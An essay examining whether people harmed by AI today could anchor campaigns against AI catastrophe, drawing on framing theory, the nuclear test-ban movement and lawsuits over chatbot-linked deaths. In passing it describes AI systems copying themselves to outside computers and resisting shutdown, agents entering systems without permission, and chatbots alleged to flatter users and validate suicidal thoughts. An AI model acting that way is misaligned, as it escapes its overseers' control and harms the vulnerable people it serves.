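# People harmed by AI today, and whether their claims would support action against AI catastrophe

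## What a justice frame is, and why AI catastrophe has no victims to build one on

Many people say that artificial intelligence companies have already wronged them. Some have lost a relative to suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Others have lost work, or have found their own faces in pornography that a stranger made with an app. A separate group of advocates fears an AI disaster on the scale of a world war, or the end of human control over what AI systems do. They want governments to restrain frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. But they have no victims to bring to a hearing, because what they fear has not happened.

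People with complaints about AI today might fill that gap. In June 2025, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an essay in Waging Nonviolence by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, urged campaigners to link wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms to insiders' warnings about existential risks to humanity, and to link the Hollywood writers' strike to walkouts by technology workers. Whether such links would hold depends on what each group is complaining about.

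Catastrophic AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction, either because people misuse it or through its own actions. Misuse would include a terrorist building a pathogen with a model's help, while a system acting on its own might copy itself to outside computers and resist shutdown. This definition excludes purely financial losses, however large. By contrast, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, was aimed at major financial damage as well as mass casualties (Wang 2024, *Contesting AI Safety*).

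### Anger needs someone to blame and someone who was hurt

Sociologists of protest observe that suffering does not produce a movement by itself. People have to come to see their situation as a wrong that someone did and that they can help put right. This interpretation is called a collective action frame. In *Talking Politics*, Gamson (1992) looked for three components in it: injustice, agency and identity.

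The injustice component is moral indignation. Gamson called it "hot cognition", a term he borrowed from psychologists for a judgement loaded with emotion. He held that it requires awareness of motivated human actors who are partly responsible for the harm. Agency is the belief that "we" can change things by acting together. Identity is the definition of that "we", usually in opposition to a "they" with other interests or values. Gamson thought that without an adversary, the target of action is likely to remain an abstraction, like hunger or war. People learn to make the best of suffering they attribute to impersonal forces, but get angry when they attribute it to the selfish acts of an identifiable group.

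For AI campaigns, a justice frame is a public account that names who is wronged, who is responsible and what is owed. In the case of AI catastrophe, it is harder to name who is wronged than who is responsible, since a small number of companies train the most capable models and their chief executives are famous. People can resent a danger that someone else has imposed on them, as passengers resent a drunk driver who gets them home safely, but those passengers know that he was drunk. A bereaved mother does not have to persuade anyone that her son is dead, but someone who resents a frontier developer for endangering humanity must first believe a forecast that many listeners do not accept.

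Identity is also a problem. Wang observes that existential safety covers all of humanity "without specifying the subject". Alongside this he quotes a question that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked in November 2023 about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes: "is that not existential for her?" A "we" that includes everyone has no obvious "they", except perhaps the developers, who would die in the same catastrophe. Harris's question also poses a difficulty for anyone who hopes to recruit that woman to a campaign about extinction, because on Harris's view the woman's claim already matters without a larger danger behind it.

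*What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (Ketelaars 2016) tested Gamson's claim about blame fairly directly, using surveys from 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain between 2009 and 2012. The surveys asked protesters why they had come, who was to blame and what should be done, and coders checked whether the 5,495 respondents repeated the organisers' arguments. When organisers blamed a specific person or organisation, about 35% of respondents repeated the charge, compared with 22% for a general agent such as "banks" and 13% for an abstract cause such as privatisation. Arguments about daily life were repeated by 13% of respondents, compared with 7% for more remote or technical arguments. Everyone surveyed had already turned up to protest, so we can't tell from these figures which arguments persuade people to come.

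Four of the 29 demonstrations were environmental, and these are the closest to the AI case. Their organisers drew only 18% of their arguments from daily life, compared with 61% at the anti-austerity marches, but they blamed specific agents about as often (40% of attributions, compared with 42%). After Ketelaars allowed for how specific the blame was, the environmental protesters repeated their organisers' attributions of blame only a little over half as often as the anti-austerity protesters did. Four demonstrations are weak evidence, but they suggest that naming a culprit may not be enough when people have yet to feel the harm.

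### What a campaign has to do with its frame

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, found little support for Gamson's claim that all collective action frames are injustice frames, and they pointed to religious and self-help movements as doubtful cases. But they conceded that injustice frames appear nearly everywhere that people demand political or economic change, and a demand to restrain frontier developers is of that type.

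Benford and Snow's own account, which they first set out in 1988, divides framing into three tasks. Diagnostic framing says what the problem is and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing offers a solution and a plan for reaching it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act themselves, since agreement alone is not enough to get them to take part.

The best comparison in their review is the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, which also organised against a catastrophe that had not occurred. Its groups disagreed bitterly about what caused the threat, with some blaming the defence industry and others blaming capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline or one or both of the superpowers. Motivation was also a problem, because the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less able they felt to affect it. They got round this by appealing to duty. So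 a movement can last for years even when the disaster it opposes has not happened and has no victims. But the disarmers could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose survivors were alive to describe what the weapons did. Advocates who fear an AI catastrophe have no earlier, smaller catastrophe of the same kind to point to.

Benford and Snow treat this as a matter of "empirical credibility", meaning whether people can point to something in the world as evidence for the claim. The claim need only be believable to the people the movement hopes to enlist, whether or not it is true. Peace groups also strengthened their case by putting former insiders on the platform, among them Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg. AI campaigners have tried the same thing with less success, at least by mid-2025. Expert testimony can make a forecast of catastrophe respectable, but it is still testimony about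 something that has not happened. When Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, said he was worried about the end of humanity, Waging Nonviolence noted that the news moved on to other subjects.

*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) introduced the idea of frame alignment, which means bringing a movement's account of a problem into line with what potential supporters already believe. Two forms of it let a campaign borrow another group's evidence. One is frame bridging, which links compatible but previously unconnected frames. In the late 1980s, West German activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their frame with those of peace, ecology, women's and labour groups. For AI, bridging would mean that a group of bereaved parents and a group worried about extinction keep their own causes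 and back a demand that serves both.

Frame extension goes further. The movement enlarges its stated interests to include something that potential supporters care about, so the extinction group would add deepfakes or layoffs to the issues it campaigns on. Benford and Snow cite case studies of the disarmament movement and of a reform movement in the Catholic Church, which found that extension led to more internal quarrels about purity, efficiency and turf. They also cite the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, where constituents extended the frame themselves in a direction that the leaders disliked. The same could happen to AI campaigners who invite in thousands of illustrators, some of whom may think that talk of extinction is advertising for AI.

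According to the review, the way a problem is diagnosed also tends to narrow the range of solutions that seem reasonable, which could affect what happens after a successful alliance. If the public comes to think of the AI problem as fake nude images, the reasonable answer is a law on fake nude images, and an advocate who then proposes limits on training frontier models appears to have changed the subject. That would be diversion, in which attention, money or political effort goes to the present harm and is lost to catastrophic risk. The hope is for carry-over, in which concern, organisation or law that begins with a present harm is extended to the catastrophic one. Framing theory allows for both outcomes and cannot settle which is more likely, though experiments with campaign messages give some indication.

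### Bodily harm and short causal chains

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink compared international campaigns on human rights in Latin America, tropical forests and violence against women with older ones, such as the campaign against slavery. The effective campaigns were most often about legal equality of opportunity or about bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short and clear causal chain linked the harm to whoever was responsible.

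The victims' innocence mattered as well as their injuries. Campaigners made more progress against the torture of political prisoners than against the torture of common criminals. The environmental campaigns with the greatest international effect tied protecting a forest to protecting the people living in it. AI advocates are now considering a similar strategy.

By this standard, an AI catastrophe would involve more bodily harm than any other issue but has a very weak causal chain. A company trains a model, the model has a dangerous ability, the safeguards fail, someone exploits the failure or the system acts by itself, and then people die. Nobody can yet identify those people, and a sceptic can dispute any step. The chain behind a deepfake is shorter, running from a user to an app to a girl at a particular school. Keck and Sikkink worked from case studies, mostly of pressure on governments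 and international institutions, so their pattern describes which campaigns have spread but can't guarantee which new ones will. It does explain why present victims appeal so much to people whose own issue has none.

### The climate precedent

Climate campaigners, who for a long time spoke largely on behalf of future generations, had a similar difficulty and partly solved it. The change was visible by 2013, when della Porta and Parks gave *Framing Prozesse in der Klimabewegung* the subtitle "from climate change to climate justice". In the justice frame, as the Public Interest Research Centre's *Framing Climate Justice* describes it, the people whom climate change affects most are the least responsible for it, and solutions should redistribute power towards them. The school strikes that grew out of Greta Thunberg's 2018 protest changed in a similar way. The young strikers spoke at first for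 their own futures, and organisers in Climate Communications' *The Rise of the Youth Climate Movement* describe how Fridays for Future came to amplify communities on the front lines. Half of American adults now think that climate change harms poorer people more than wealthier ones, according to the FrameWorks Institute's *Narrative Change in the Climate Justice Movement*, although campaigning is only one possible reason for that. The Public Interest Research Centre also warns that the justice frame is not straightforward to use.

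AI advocates can copy only part of this. A flood today and a worse flood in 2060 share a cause, so cutting emissions for the sake of today's victims also protects later ones. A deepfake and a loss of control may have no cause in common. An image generator produces a fake nude of a classmate because a user asked for it, whereas a system that escapes its developer's control is acting without anyone's instructions. A law that makes websites take down the images doesn't change how frontier models are trained. Benford and Snow report a hypothesis from the German sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht that a frame can reach more groups the more problems it covers, provided that people can plausibly connect those problems. Climate campaigners can point to a shared physical cause. AI campaigners would have to establish the connection separately for each complaint, which is why a shared cause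 is one of the six tests for judging a claimant group.

### Who the claimants are

A claimant group consists of people who say that an AI company has wronged them now, whether or not they have gone to court. Bereaved families blame chatbot makers for suicides and other deaths that followed conversations with their products. Targets of deepfakes, most of them women and girls, have had their photographs turned into sexual images. Displaced workers say that employers have used AI to replace them or push down their pay, a fear that helped cause the 2023 strikes by Hollywood's writers and actors. Data labelers sort and grade the material used to train models, often for low wages, and sometimes have to read or watch horrific things all day. Artists and writers object that developers copied their work without permission or payment to train models. Neighbours of data centres complain of noise, dirty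 air, and strain on local water and electricity. The last group consists of people and organisations whose computer systems have been entered without permission by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Of all these groups' complaints, theirs most resembles a loss of control.

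## Six tests for judging a claimant group

Public sympathy for a claimant group is a poor guide to whether its case would help prevent an AI catastrophe. A campaign has to judge separately whether the group can support a justice frame and whether that frame would have any bearing on catastrophe. Four of the tests below cover the first question and two cover the second. They are rules of thumb, based partly on sociologists' observations of campaigns that spread, and a group that fails them may still have a good claim.

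### Whether the group can support a justice frame

An injury is visible if a stranger can recognise it without accepting a theory about AI. The evidence to look for is named people and an independent record of what happened to them, such as a death certificate, a medical file or a dismissal letter. An exposure that might make people ill later is a weaker case. So is a loss spread across a whole occupation, where economists may detect lower pay but no single worker can show that hers would otherwise have been higher.

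The injury must also be traceable to a frontier developer. An analyst can check this by listing every decision between the company's conduct and the injury, and who made it. If someone is harmed while using a chatbot that the developer itself runs, the list is short. If a small firm takes a freely available model, removes its safeguards and sells an app, and a stranger then misuses the app, the developer is several decisions away and most of the anger will probably be directed at the firm. A campaign against that firm may be justified, but it puts little pressure on the companies that train the most capable models. It also helps to ask whether the injury would have happened even if the developer had behaved differently.

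A group has an organised voice of its own when it has members, spokespeople and some money, and can refuse an ally's requests. Its independence can be judged by who founded it, who pays its staff and who speaks for it at hearings. If catastrophe advocates do all three, the claimants are giving evidence for someone else's campaign, and opponents will soon point that out. An independent group is harder to work with, since it may reject the demand the advocates care about, but it can keep going after the newspapers lose interest.

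The last of these four tests is whether the group would still have demands if the company paid every claimant and repaired the product. The group's written demands usually show this. People who want compensation for a past injury may have nothing left to demand once they are paid, and a settlement may also require them to keep quiet. But a group that wants the company to change how it tests its products, or to open its records, would still have a claim after being paid.

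### Whether the frame would reach catastrophe

The shared-cause test is whether the present harm arises from the same conduct or technical failure that could produce a catastrophe. A vague description makes the test too easy to pass, since "companies put profit before safety" fits a death linked to a chatbot, a polluted river and an engineered pandemic. A stricter check is to describe the present harm and the possible catastrophe in specific terms and see how much the descriptions share. The strongest match is a shared technical failure, such as a system taking actions its developer had forbidden. A shared practice, such as releasing a model before safety staff finish testing it, is a weaker match but still useful, because a rule against the practice would apply in both cases.

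The overlapping-remedy test is whether meeting the claimants' demands would also reduce catastrophic risk. A campaign should first consider whether any step on the way to a catastrophe would become harder if the claimants won everything they want. It should then consider the same question if they got only the smallest concession that would satisfy most of them. The second answer matters more, because the company or the government, not the claimants, chooses what to offer.

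A group can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A law that made developers insure against every serious injury might restrain dangerous research even if the injuries that prompted it had nothing to do with loss of control. Conversely, the same technology might cause both a group's injuries and a catastrophe, but the remedy might prevent only the injuries. Groups that do well on the first four tests and badly on these two need the most care from people trying to prevent catastrophe, because they will draw a lot of attention but may direct very little of it to catastrophic risk.

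### How concern carries over, and how it gets lost

Concern about a present injury can contribute to action against catastrophic risk through people's beliefs, coalitions or legal institutions. Someone who learns that a developer ignored warnings about a suicidal user may find it easier to believe that it would ignore warnings about a dangerous model, and researchers can test for that change with surveys and experiments. A coalition can work without a change in belief, since frame bridging lets each group keep its own beliefs. The evidence in that case is who signs, testifies and pays. The legal route is probably the slowest. Lawmakers create a reporting duty or an inspection power for a present harm, and officials later use it against a larger danger that nobody had in mind when the law passed.

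Diversion also takes three forms, which tend to occur at different times. Diversion of attention can happen from the start, because reporters, legislators and donors have limited time and usually favor a harm shown in photographs over a forecast. Substitution happens during bargaining, when a campaign or a government swaps a hard demand for an easier one that the claimants will accept. Closure happens after the present harm is fixed, when the public concludes that the problem is over and supporters stop campaigning. All three are difficult to prove, because proof depends on what people would otherwise have done. A senator who spends a year on deepfakes might otherwise have spent it on frontier models, or on something unrelated to AI, such as farm subsidies.

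### Nuclear weapons had victims

The disarmament campaign could point to victims of nuclear testing as well as to the hibakusha, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1954 a series of American hydrogen-bomb tests spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and, as the historian Paul Boyer recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), brought illness and death to the crew of the Lucky Dragon, Japanese fishermen working 85 miles from the test site. Fallout then reached people far from any explosion. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was turning up in wheat and milk.

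This is about as strong as a shared cause gets. Nobody needed an analogy to connect the contaminated milk with the threat to cities, because the device a government tested was the same one that would destroy a city if used.

*Resisting the Bomb*, Wittner's history of the disarmament movement, traces the growth of a worldwide grassroots campaign from the 1954 nuclear tests. By then the hibakusha, the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, had lived with their injuries for nine years, so the existence of victims can't by itself explain the timing. Fallout may explain it, because it gave parents in Missouri a reason to fear for their own children, but the hydrogen bomb was also new and made the prospect of war much worse.

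Concern about tests went together with concern about war. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) formed in 1957 and became the most important American group campaigning against testing. At a rally that filled Madison Square Garden in May 1960, its speakers called for an end to the whole arms race. According to Boyer, 77 percent of Americans wanted the temporary halt in testing to continue by late 1959. He adds that opposition weakened whenever relations with the Soviet Union grew tense, which suggests that fear of fallout competed with fear of the Soviets.

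### The Baby Tooth Survey

Fallout was a poor candidate for visible injury because nobody can see or feel strontium-90. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, found a way to show people that it was inside their children. The body deposits strontium in bones and teeth, much as it does calcium. In 1958 the committee began collecting baby teeth in a project directed by the physician Louise Zibold Reiss, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

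Women volunteers ran the collection. The *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* describes how they sent forms home with schoolchildren and stocked them in libraries and later in drugstores, and how a federal grant of $197,454 paid for a laboratory. Children who gave a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The study had collected more than 300,000 teeth when it ended in 1970, according to *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011).

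The laboratory scientist, Harold Rosenthal, relied on the fact that the crown of a tooth barely exchanges minerals once it has formed, so that it keeps a record of the diet at that time. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, reported that for bottle-fed children a simple equation fitted the results:

$$C_T = K C_D$$

Here *C_T* is the strontium-90 in the tooth crown and *C_D* is the strontium-90 in the local cow's milk, both in picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium. The constant *K* was 0.63 for baby incisors and 0.77 for second molars. Levels in the teeth rose from almost nothing before 1950 to peaks of 10.6 in incisors and 14.6 in molars in late 1963 and early 1964, when levels in the milk also peaked. With the equation, the campaign could use measurements to trace strontium-90 from bomb to milk to child.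 Nobody could tell from a tooth whose bomb was responsible, but only four countries had tested nuclear bombs by 1963.

Accounts of the survey usually give a more dramatic number. Mangano puts the strontium-90 in the teeth of St. Louis children born in 1963 at 50 times the level in those born in 1950. Washington University's Becker Medical Library gives a hundredfold rise for births between 1945 and 1965. The multiple depends heavily on the starting year because levels before 1950 were close to zero.

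Neither multiple can have influenced the politicians of 1963, because a child born that year would not lose an incisor until about 1969. Reiss published the survey's early results in *Science* in 1961 as *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. They came from 20,439 teeth collected in 1959 and 1960, mostly from children who must have been born in the early 1950s. Rosenthal later gave an average of 0.45 picocuries for St. Louis births between 1952 and 1954, less than a twentieth of the eventual peak in incisors. If the survey helped to win a treaty, it did so by showing small but rising amounts of strontium-90 and by involving a very large number of families.

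How much it helped is uncertain. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty. The university's Becker Medical Library, in an account of its own dentists' work, credits the early results and a federal study of underweight births and childhood cancer with helping to persuade President Kennedy to negotiate. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, points instead to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which gave the negotiations new impetus, and to the efforts of Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman.

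The survey measured exposure but, as the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health notes, did not follow the children's health, so it also never showed that anyone was ill. Rosenthal himself wrote that the biological effects of such levels were unknown. Mangano, who runs a project that has since studied the leftover teeth, cites a 2002 federal estimate of 15,000 cancer deaths from fallout across the United States, but that estimate was not peer reviewed.

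Leung, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, traced 4,209 of the original donors. Those who had lived within a kilometre of the creek, which was polluted by wartime uranium processing, had 1.85 times the odds of radiation-sensitive cancers compared with those who had lived more than 20 kilometres away. This is evidence about the creek's waste and doesn't show whether fallout harmed the children. By a strict standard, then, the St. Louis children were exposed to fallout but had no proven injury from it. The campaign succeeded anyway, perhaps because parents objected to strontium in their children's teeth without needing proof that it had caused cancer.

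### What the treaty stopped

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. Its preamble, in the National Archives text, lists three aims: general and complete disarmament, an end to all nuclear test explosions "for all time", and an end to radioactive contamination of the environment. The articles mostly serve the third aim. They ban explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. According to the U.S. Department of State, underground tests remained legal unless they sent radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country that carried them out. The negotiators thus separated legal from illegal tests by where the fallout went, and did not limit which weapons a government could develop.

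The governments that signed kept testing. The counts below are totals of the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* for the five years before 1963 and the five years after.

| Country | Tests 1958–1962 | Tests 1964–1968 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 183 | 229 |
| Soviet Union | 172 | 75 |
| Britain | 7 | 3 |
| France | 6 | 22 |
| China | 0 | 8 |
| All countries | 368 | 337 |

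The comparison needs some care because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing from late 1958 until September 1961, which lowers the earlier figures, and then rushed to test in 1962, when the world total reached 178. Soviet testing fell by more than half after the treaty. But American testing increased, as Boyer also observed, and some of the new underground explosions were fifty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 tests over the nuclear era, of which about 600 had taken place by the end of 1963. Most of the later tests were underground, but France and China, which had not signed the treaty, continued to test in the open air.

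The partial test ban treaty worked for people worried about fallout in milk. In St. Louis, the strontium-90 in milk fell from an average of 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967. But the treaty did not satisfy people worried about war, because the bombs remained and laboratories kept improving them. One arms-control specialist whom Boyer quotes called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". A ban on all tests would have satisfied both groups, but the partial ban was the smaller concession.

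Moving nuclear tests underground did nothing for the hibakusha, the people injured by the atomic bombs in 1945, who wanted to abolish the weapons altogether. Their national organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, formed in 1956 and was still campaigning when it received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. The parents of St. Louis had a larger audience in 1960, but they were objecting to continuing exposure to fallout, so their claim shrank as that exposure fell.

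### Whether the treaty demobilised the movement

Boyer gives the best-known account of what happened next. Articles about nuclear weapons in American magazines dropped steeply after 1963. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965. In January 1964 the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists was already complaining that the treaty, the calm over Cuba and signs of better relations with Moscow had turned the public's attention elsewhere.

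This looks like closure, and in part it probably was. Boyer attributes the decline partly to the appearance of progress that the treaties gave, and to the loss of immediacy once explosions had disappeared from the news and the stockpile had begun to seem unreal. But he also blames the glowing publicity for civilian nuclear power, the Vietnam War, the indifference of the student New Left, and a theory of deterrence that made large arsenals seem reassuring and that only a small circle of experts could discuss. We also cannot use the polls to date the decline to the treaty, because the Berlin and Cuban crises also fell between 1959 and 1965, and the question covered war in general.

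Wittner's figures make a sudden collapse harder to believe, at least outside the United States. In *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998), he estimates that 200,000 people in 13 countries joined the antinuclear Easter marches of 1962. By 1964, after the treaty, the number was half a million in 20 countries. He places the movement's disintegration later and blames the politics and culture of the late 1960s, which the movement had helped to create. The two historians may be describing different places, since Boyer writes about Americans and Wittner about the world. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, a warmly sympathetic account of the movement, also accepts that the treaty and the thaw with Moscow convinced many activists that the crisis was over, and adds that others were exhausted.

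Attention shifted from nuclear weapons to a different present harm, the Vietnam War. "The Bomb was a potential menace; Vietnam was actuality," Boyer writes. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 63 percent of Americans listed Vietnam among the nation's most important problems and 2 percent listed the danger of nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, testing and the spread of nuclear weapons shared item nine on an agenda otherwise about Vietnam, and in 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name. The timing doesn't clearly separate Vietnam's effect from that of closure. The Student Peace Union folded nearly a year before the big American escalation of February 1965, which suggests the treaty was the cause. But a student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin had dropped the nuclear issue in autumn 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam.

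The student radicals' experience also bears on coalitions. Many of them had come out of the campaign against nuclear testing, so organisation did carry over to a new movement, but it took activists away from nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, Students for a Democratic Society, the main New Left group, sent organisers into poor neighbourhoods to build a wider movement around residents' grievances. They found that residents ranked the arms race well below garbage collection. The organisers were not trying to recruit for disarmament, so this doesn't show whether they could have. Still, the residents' grievances shared no cause with nuclear war, and listening to them took the organisers further from that issue.

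Boyer and Wittner disagree most about the treaty's value. Boyer argues that the agreements of the 1960s and early 1970s mostly gave the appearance of control while both sides built better weapons. The 1972 limits on missile launchers, for instance, did not stop the United States from fitting several warheads to each missile. Wittner (2023), in *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world*, argues that the treaty and its successors helped to curb the arms race and prevent nuclear war. He gives the movement much of the credit. In a talk that the Wilson Center summarised, he attributed both the 1958 testing halt and Kennedy's signature to public pressure.

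The testing figures support Boyer on whether weapons development slowed in the United States. They can't show whether the treaties made war less likely, because nobody knows what the 1970s would have been like without them. Public interest returned with the mass protests of the late 1970s and early 1980s, long after the two superpowers had moved their tests underground. Wittner credits those protests with pushing President Reagan towards eliminating a whole class of missiles. So the movement could revive without the grievance over fallout, even after hardly existing for about fifteen years.

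Carry-over through legal institutions took longer still. The preamble to the 1963 treaty had committed the signatories to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. The Arms Control Association credits it with creating a strong norm against testing. The treaty is still not in force, because nine countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

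## Families suing over chatbot deaths and injuries

A campaign looking for someone harmed by AI companies would probably think first of a parent whose child died after months of talking to a chatbot. Dozens of families and survivors are suing, mostly over ChatGPT. At least ten state governments have also filed suits, nine of them against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. No court has yet found that a chatbot caused anyone's death. Most of what is public about the conversations comes from the plaintiffs' filings, whose conclusions the companies dispute.

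### The suits so far

Megan Garcia began the litigation in October 2024 by suing Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after spending months talking to fictional characters on the app. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders back. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case. Other families followed, and Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported three new complaints in two days that September. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury heard her case and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling. Early in 2026 Kentucky also sued Character Technologies, accusing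 it of deceptive practices, according to the psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026).

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide that April at age 16. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits were filed on a single day in November 2025. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), the plaintiffs are families of people who died by suicide and survivors who say that ChatGPT drove them into delusions that led to involuntary commitment, debt or lost professional reputations.

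In 2026 the claims spread to overdoses, medical advice and mass shootings.

| Suit | Filed | Injury alleged | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | October 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled, January 2026 |
| Raine | August 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old | In a joint California proceeding |
| Shamblin, Lacey and five others | November 2025 | Four deaths and three cases of delusion | In the joint proceeding |
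| Estates of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg | December 2025 | A son killed his mother and then himself | One suit in the joint proceeding, one in federal court |
| Tumbler Ridge families (seven suits) | April 2026 | School shooting in British Columbia | No ruling reported |
| Florida State University families and survivors | From May 2026 | Mass shooting in 2025 | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss |
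| Nelson | May 2026 | Fatal overdose of a 19-year-old | No ruling reported |
| Habib | October 2026 | Suicide of a 15-year-old | Lawyers expect it to join the joint proceeding |
| Hill and Works | October 2026 | Psychosis in two adults | Same as Habib |
| Wan | October 2026 | Death of a 31-year-old who had cut her epilepsy medicine | No ruling reported |
| Florida, then eight more states | June and October 2026 | Deception about safety, and harm to children | No ruling reported |

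Nobody keeps an official count. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product-liability suits against AI companies in early November 2025, eight of them against OpenAI. By October 2026, Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* referred to dozens. Court orders, law firms and news reports together describe a little over 30 private suits against OpenAI for death or injury.

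In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated twelve of the California cases, so that one judge in San Francisco would handle the evidence and legal arguments they share. It also halted all twelve until that judge was appointed. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, and they had the most to lose from delay, since *OpenAI launches shopping assistant alongside Google AI Overview issues*, a news roundup from late 2025, reported that their case would go to a jury in 2026. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was choosing which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of late November, the press had reported no new trial date.

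The rulings so far have been about procedure or whether a case may continue. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the Soelberg estate's suit go ahead alongside the one in state court. He decided only that he did not have to wait for the state court, though The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* presents this as a defeat for OpenAI. The closest thing to a verdict comes from social media cases. Courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to young users in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026).

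### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the families rely on product liability, the law that covers exploding tyres and unsafe drugs. In California, they can win a design defect claim without showing that OpenAI was careless, if they show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. The petition in the Superior Court of California case lists the features they object to: ChatGPT remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, kept prompting users to continue, and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. The families also claim that OpenAI failed to warn of dangers it knew or should have known about, and that it was negligent, which requires them to show a lack of reasonable care.

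Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. This makes the states' task easier in one respect, because they can win by showing that the claims misled people, without proving that a particular conversation led to a particular death.

Before a case reaches a jury, the court may have to decide whether a chatbot's words are a product. American law protects speech strongly, and judges have been reluctant to let people sue over the ideas in a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product-liability claim from two people who fell gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass. A chatbot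 that gives one person continuous advice resembles both in some ways. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway was not prepared at that early stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech. She allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

OpenAI is now contesting this point in Florida. In response to the university shooting suits, it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). The motion also matters to people concerned about catastrophe, because a developer could make the same argument if its model explained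 to a terrorist how to grow a pathogen.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The parents of Sam Nelson, the 19-year-old who died of an overdose, cite this rule in their complaint. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026) quotes their lawyers saying that OpenAI must pay "no matter how clever, independent, willful, spiteful, uncontrolled" its creation may be. That overstates the law, because defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. Nelson also died in May 2025, before the law took effect, so a court may have to decide whether it applies to his case. But the rule covers all AI systems, so a company whose agent escaped its control couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent either.

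### What OpenAI says about causation and safeguards

OpenAI argued in response to the Raines' lawsuit that Adam's death, if anything could be said to have caused it, resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. Older law gives the company some support, because courts have traditionally treated a suicide as the person's own act and, with some exceptions, have not held others responsible for it. They often treat a crime by a third party the same way unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

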